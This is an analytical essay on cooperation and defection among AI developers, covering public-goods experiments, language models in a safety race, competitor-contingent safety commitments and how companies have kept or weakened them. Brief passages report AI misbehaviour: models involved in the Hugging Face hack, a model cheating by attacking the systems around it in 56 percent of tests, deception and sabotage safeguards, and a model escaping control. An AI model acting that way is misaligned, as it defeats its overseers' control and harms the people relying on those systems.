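A group in which most people are willing to cooperate can still end up with almost no cooperation. Suppose three members of a group of four give whatever the other members gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. The three start by giving all 20 of their tokens. Each sees two contributions of 20 and one of zero, and so gives 13.3 in the next round. Their contributions then fall to 8.9, 5.9, 4.0 and, in the sixth round, 2.6. If the fourth member had also been a conditional cooperator, all four could have kept giving 20 indefinitely.

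Fischbacher and colleagues found that most conditional cooperators give somewhat less than they expect others to give, so contributions would drift downwards even without a free rider. They concluded that stable cooperation is very unlikely when people interact anonymously.

A developer often faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to let an outside auditor test a model before release. In a group of six developers, one might refuse regardless of what the others do. The other five would all comply if everyone did, but they tolerate different numbers of defectors: none, one, two, three and four. After the first refusal, the developer that tolerates no defectors also defects. That makes two defectors, which is too many for the developer that tolerates only one, and so on until nobody complies.

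*One bad apple?* (2015) found this kind of contagion in the laboratory. Groups with more selfish members did worse, partly because those members contributed less and partly because conditional cooperators also cut their contributions. These cuts were larger in groups with more selfish members. Knowing how many selfish members their group contained made little difference.

Full compliance can therefore be fragile for a different reason from the one in premise 2. Conditional cooperators may defect one after another if they see a single defection, even though the compliance of others does not tempt them to defect.

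Some researchers doubt that conditional cooperation explains the decline in contributions. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* varied whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could respond to others' contributions. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they also had information about others. Most players also showed confusion about the payoffs when their partners were computers. On this account, people give at first because they misunderstand the game, and stop once they learn that giving costs them money.

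Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) continue the dispute in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, criticising a study that had ruled out confusion as an explanation. In one of its two experiments, 74 percent of participants got a question about the game wrong even after passing a quiz on its incentives. If the learning account is right, laboratory games overstate how far companies would cooperate, since a company already knows what safety work costs it. A defector would then have less goodwill to destroy, and a standard would depend more on penalties.

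### What punishment changed

Penalties work well in these games. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999, published in shorter form in the *American Economic Review* in 2000) used the same payoffs as the Zurich game above, with 112 students playing for ten rounds at a time. In one condition, members saw what each person had given and could then pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

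A purely selfish player would never pay for this in the last round, or when playing with strangers. Selfish players who expected everyone else to be selfish too would therefore ignore the threat. Yet average contributions, out of 20 tokens, rose sharply:

| Group | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
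| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 53 percent of people gave nothing in the last round when punishment was not possible, and 82.5 percent gave everything they had when it was. People in these groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which reduced their earnings for the round by about two-thirds.

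Without punishment, a cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. Similarly, a developer that responds to a rival's breach by cutting its own safety work also hurts the developers that complied. A penalty aimed at the defector avoids that damage and gives the others a reason to keep complying. Fehr and Gächter cite a theoretical result that a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating when nobody can punish, while even a minority willing to punish can sustain full cooperation. But participants in their experiment saw every contribution exactly and at no cost, which AI developers cannot do with each other's safety work.

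### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the two-company race to seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions. Each model played against itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

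Each model showed a narrower range of behaviour than people did. When the researchers sorted the races by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Nearly all of that model's decisions were unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and almost none were when it was 90 percent. People's behaviour changed much less with the risk.

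The models also differed in how much their moves depended on the rival's conduct. For each group of players, the researchers trained a program to predict the next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. So although GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, it showed little sign of conditional cooperation.

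These results are weak evidence of how a company would act, because a model's play depends heavily on its instructions. Among the models the researchers tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a detailed comprehension test. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

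Models that reason at length before answering are not necessarily more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested language models in public-goods games with sanctions and found that reasoning models became free riders.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. In each round, the companies divided a fixed sum in proportion to their speeds, much like the six developers sharing a market of 60, and the safe ones paid an extra cost. The rates of unsafe play were:

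| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of companies grew. This comparison is rough because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Every company in a race ran on the same model, so these races also can't show how one determined defector would affect a group of conditional cooperators.

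## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Several AI companies promise certain safeguards in their safety frameworks but reserve the right to lower them if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. These competitor-contingent commitments are a form of conditional cooperation.

Companies usually justify these commitments by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. They reason that if one company's model will already help a terrorist build a biological weapon, another company's refusal to help protects nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared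 their own risk with that of competitors' models, openly or by implication. The researchers write that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### How the clauses developed

Under its September 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

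In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary competition. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

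Google DeepMind added a broader condition in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 and now argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers apply them. It also allows itself weaker security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

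OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has the most conditions. If a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area of risk, but only if it

1. rigorously confirms what the rival has done,
2. judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
3. publicly acknowledges the change, and
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

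The fourth condition prevents OpenAI from undercutting the least careful developer, though OpenAI could still follow that developer most of the way down.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this definition could let a rival's equally dangerous model keep Meta's below the threshold, and Meta would never have to announce that it was lowering its standards. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

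### Three judgements about a rival

To use such a clause responsibly, a company must first judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how much risk the company would add by lowering its own safeguards.

A developer can easily overrate a rival's model, especially if it relies on press releases or on tests that differ from its own. Developers struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

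A company can also underrate the rival's safeguards. Developers keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider testing a finished model cannot see everything its developer did before release. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure can bias the assessment. A company has an incentive to judge its rival careless if doing so would save it time and money.

How much risk a second unguarded model adds depends on the kind of harm. It adds nothing to the risk of terrorism only if the terrorist already knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely, since two models may have complementary strengths. The argument that a second model adds no risk is even weaker for accidents. If a second chatbot starts giving dangerous medical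 advice, it harms its own users, in addition to those the first was already harming. Similarly, if one unguarded model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, adding another like it nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

The clauses therefore make the most sense if the danger depends only on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's earlier model. If each developer adds to the total risk, every company that uses its clause increases the danger.

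A company that removes a safeguard may also expose itself to lawsuits. Williams and colleagues point out that if the company recognised a danger and once guarded against it, it can hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. They compare the company to one of five mines where a worker was exposed to asbestos, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though no single owner's precautions could have saved the worker.

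### From one defection to six

Williams and colleagues describe two ways these clauses could weaken safety standards. One defector could set off a sudden collapse, or many small reductions could add up unnoticed.

To see how a collapse might work, suppose that each of six developers has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with full safeguards and a 1 percent chance with lowered ones. At first all six have full safeguards, and the total risk is 0.6 percent. Developer A then lowers its safeguards to save money. The others have clauses that take effect after different numbers of rivals have done the same:

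| Developer | Lowers its safeguards when | Total yearly risk afterwards | Increase over the previous total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | It chooses to | 1.5% | 150% |
| B | One other developer has | 2.4% | 59% |
| C | Two others have | 3.3% | 37% |
| D | Three others have | 4.1% | 27% |
| E | Four others have | 5.0% | 21% |
| F | Five others have | 5.9% | 17% |

Each developer adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, but the relative increase shrinks as the total grows. Developer F can truthfully report that it raised the total by only about a sixth, even though the total is by then nearly ten times what it was at the start.

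Cooperation among conditional cooperators in a laboratory can unravel in the same way, but these developers act on written rules, so the people who write the rules can look for the point at which developers would stop following one another. If B waited until two others had lowered their safeguards, nobody would follow A, and the total would stay at 1.5 percent.

A mistake could have the same effect as a real defection. Suppose A still has its full safeguards but the others wrongly believe it has lowered them. B lowers its own, C counts A and B as two defectors and does the same, and so on through F. Five developers have then weakened their safeguards because of a false positive, a finding of breach against a developer that complied.

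Safety can decline gradually without any developer defecting. If the six developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a 5 percent rise in total risk as too small to matter, total risk rises by 34 percent in one round and reaches 2.4 times its original level after three.

Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company using such a clause, so the chain remains only a possibility. But in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected to face the situation the clause was meant for.

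### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

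Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", though the company considers it likely enough to prepare for.

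Anthropic defected openly when it dropped the promise, because it publicly weakened its own standard. It did so before the feared situation had arisen. Its stated motive fits an assurance game better than premise 2, because it wrote about the danger of being careful alone, not about gaining a lead while others were careful. This is only modest evidence against premise 2, since a company that wanted such a lead would be unlikely to say so.

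Competition was only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic would have struggled to keep a promise to meet that standard even if every rival had made the same promise.

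The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. They differ more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal or misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

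Anthropic now has a procedure for arguments based on marginal risk. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

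### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| When the promise applies | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
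| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

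A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to AI research has probably doubled the pace of progress. The three promises are the same as in the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

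Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if the leading developers are close together and even one competitor has a highly capable model with weak safeguards, however careful the others are. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot show that every competitor has contained the risk. Close races are common by Amodei's account, which describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

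Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy reverses the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong requirements, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would often lead to the same result if every company could see its rivals' safeguards. But when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the weaker requirements now stay in place instead of the strong ones. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether a promise applies.

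Williams and Freund, both of GovAI, also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, but publishing a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

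Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and its Risk Reports cover the models it uses internally as well as those it sells. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had left the promise in place and then relied on the 2024 exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep.

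Their defence is persuasive about honesty but less so about the effect on other companies. Rivals that relied on Anthropic's promise now have less reason to make demanding promises of their own, even if Anthropic never intended to keep that promise.

### Matching a rival's stronger safeguards

Conditional promises can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

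There is some evidence that companies follow one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so since. But publishing a framework demands little of a company, and Anthropic's general promise to match better safeguards covers only those it could adopt at a cost similar to or lower than its competitor's. A developer has little to gain by defecting when matching its competitors is easy.

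Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that the method also speeds up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that rivals will copy Anthropic's speed along with its safeguards, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best safeguards are inadequate.

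Promises to match can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose all six developers promised to adopt strong safeguards once every competitor had them. If they all started with strong safeguards, each would have to keep them as long as the others did, but if they all started with weak ones, no developer would ever have to strengthen them. For that to change, at least one developer has to act first without a guarantee that the others will follow, or all six have to act together.

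### The slowdown statements of September 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. In June, Anthropic had set out two conditions for a pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading developers would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

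On 12 September the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. About an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening, though he said the details needed work.

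*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic committed immediately to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, would require developers in democratic countries to act together, in some cases with legal help from governments. The third was coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown, because Chinese developers would overtake American developers who slowed by more than their lead.

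Altman matched the promise about evaluators within days. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The other steps were less definite. Berkowitz notes that the companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the statements had been a bid for rules that favoured them.

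Two of the four companies have also reported delays. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, shortly before the essay appeared, OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He gave security and alignment as the main reasons, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

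These unilateral delays do not show that the industry as a whole is slowing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that, according to one group, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A six-week delay is compatible with that pace. But a company that believed premise 2 and cared only about its lead would have had no reason to delay while its rivals were promising restraint.

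### When a conditional promise deters defection

A clause that lets developers lower their safeguards after a rival lowers its own can also work as a threat. In the earlier example of a market worth 60, each of six developers gets 10 per period when all comply. A lone defector gets 13.25. If the other five then defect too and never return to the standard, the original defector gets 6.40 in every later period. If they retaliate after one period, defecting pays only for a developer that values profit in the next period at less than about 47 percent of the same profit now.

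Delay weakens the threat of retaliation. A developer that values each period at 90 percent of the one before should comply if its advantage from defecting would last seven periods or fewer, and defect if it would last longer. Secrecy delays retaliation against defectors and also makes mistaken retaliation against compliers more likely.

The threat also has to involve at least three other developers. The original defector had a payoff of 10 before defecting. It gets 11.66 if one other developer defects in response, 10.20 if two do, and 8.85 if three do. A chain of defections that stops after the first or second developer limits the damage from a mistake, but does not deter deliberate defection. A chain that continues through all the developers does deter it, but puts the whole standard at risk.

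Conditional promises are most likely to stabilise compliance when developers start from strong safeguards and can see each other's safeguards quickly and accurately. Defection is most likely to spread when companies judge their rivals on private or doubtful evidence and compare themselves with the least careful developer. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation makes a mistaken response less likely, but also gives a real defector more time to benefit before anyone responds.

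## How far AI developers have kept their safety commitments

A developer's decision to comply may depend on whether its rivals do, but few people have tried to measure compliance. The most detailed attempt covers the White House commitments of 2023, which seven companies originally made. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

### Scores for the White House commitments

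Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Each of the 16 companies earned a point on an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

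The companies earned 53 percent of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent. The averages for each commitment vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
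| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing models by trying to make them misbehave) | 35% |
| Using AI to tackle society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last commitment has two averages because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. The 92 percent average at the top overstates compliance, since half the companies make no audio or image models and got most of their points for that commitment automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent.

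All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger the pledge lists, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. Customers cannot see how well a company protects its weights, so a company that cared only about its lead would neglect this work first. The scores are consistent with such neglect, but companies may also disclose little about their defences because the details would help thieves.

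Wang and colleagues can score only what companies disclose, and seven of the eight commitments did not require them to disclose anything. A company that kept 80 percent of its commitments but disclosed only two-thirds of the ones it kept would score 53 percent, the same as a company that kept 53 percent and disclosed them all. A score of zero therefore means that the researchers found no evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach.

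Companies' own accounts of their compliance are no more reliable. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what is public. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that pays people to find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

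The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it requires a public document. The deadline was February 2025. By November of that year, four companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy. The remaining eight are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, and three Chinese developers: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. None is a leading American developer. Z.ai and Mistral still had no such policy in June 2026.

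Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median score. They also found that many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The number of published frameworks is therefore no guide to how many signatories would keep the most demanding Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risk they could not reduce enough.

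### The 2026 AI Safety Index

In July 2026 a broader review drew wide press coverage. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from a year earlier:

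| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

The top four companies all improved, but the institute found that all four had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. A company can evidently do more safety work overall while withdrawing the pledge that might hurt its business most. Comparisons between years are rough because the institute changed some of the indicators and reviewers.

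The index grades safety practice as a whole, including conduct no company promised to avoid, such as selling to the military, so a bad grade does not prove that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for example, got an F but never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

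### How companies have fallen short

Individual cases show how promises fail. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has collected many of them, but its list is meant to make the case against the companies, so their replies matter too.

Mistral promised to publish a framework but did not. When the index gave it the lowest score, Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights, since their customers decide how to use the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. That might justify an unusual framework, but it does not explain why Mistral has none.

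Google may have published a safety report late. On 12 February 2026 it released an upgrade of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons at length. The upgrade scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean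 the public had access to that model for seven days before Google published the report on it.

xAI narrowed a threshold as soon as it became inconvenient. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it chats.

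Other companies changed the policy itself. New England Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) says companies have "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. "Quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which announced its decision to drop its promise to pause and defended it at length. The word better describes Google DeepMind, which reworded its framework in a way that the index's reviewers thought effectively voided its earlier promises to pause.

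A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second, less detailed framework to comply with it. Gallagher points out that this left the more detailed promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy without legal force.

The same law made an accusation against OpenAI more serious. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as its first to pose a "High" risk in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, requires safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

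OpenAI denied any violation. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to test this. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the breach remains an allegation.

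A second accusation followed the Hugging Face hack in July. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the framework's highest level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models behind the hack had reached that level. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models qualified as Critical but conceded that the definition left room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited any of the most severe kind.

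Google, xAI and OpenAI all argued in their defence that a rule did not apply to the model in question. A company that can decide this for itself has little need to break a rule openly or lie about it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic gave in, but outsiders would struggle to tell if a company had, even if it published all its test results.

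### When safety cost a developer time or money

OpenAI also provides the best-documented case of a developer accepting substantial expense and delay. After the Hugging Face hack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was partial, with smaller-scale training and product work continuing.

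OpenAI then found that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its own announcements give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and that its largest run was still on hold |
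| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public |

OpenAI held back the run when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and restarted it four days before announcing that the model had reached that level. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI took precautions before it was certain they were needed. It did not stop all development of Astra, and it alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. The release described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came only 27 days after the first warning.

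OpenAI has some evidence that its safety work helped. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the hack, in which a model given very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself, and it had been working on some of Astra's alignment training well before the pause.

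OpenAI's motives for pausing are also hard to separate. It had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and another would have brought more lawsuits and stronger demands for regulation. A company that cared only about profit might have paused too, so the pause is weaker evidence of goodwill, but it is good evidence that unsafe speed isn't always profitable.

On the eve of the White House accord, OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Showing caution was unusually valuable at that moment, but OpenAI still gave up the revenue from a model that was ready to sell.

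Anthropic lost business by keeping its own rule. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

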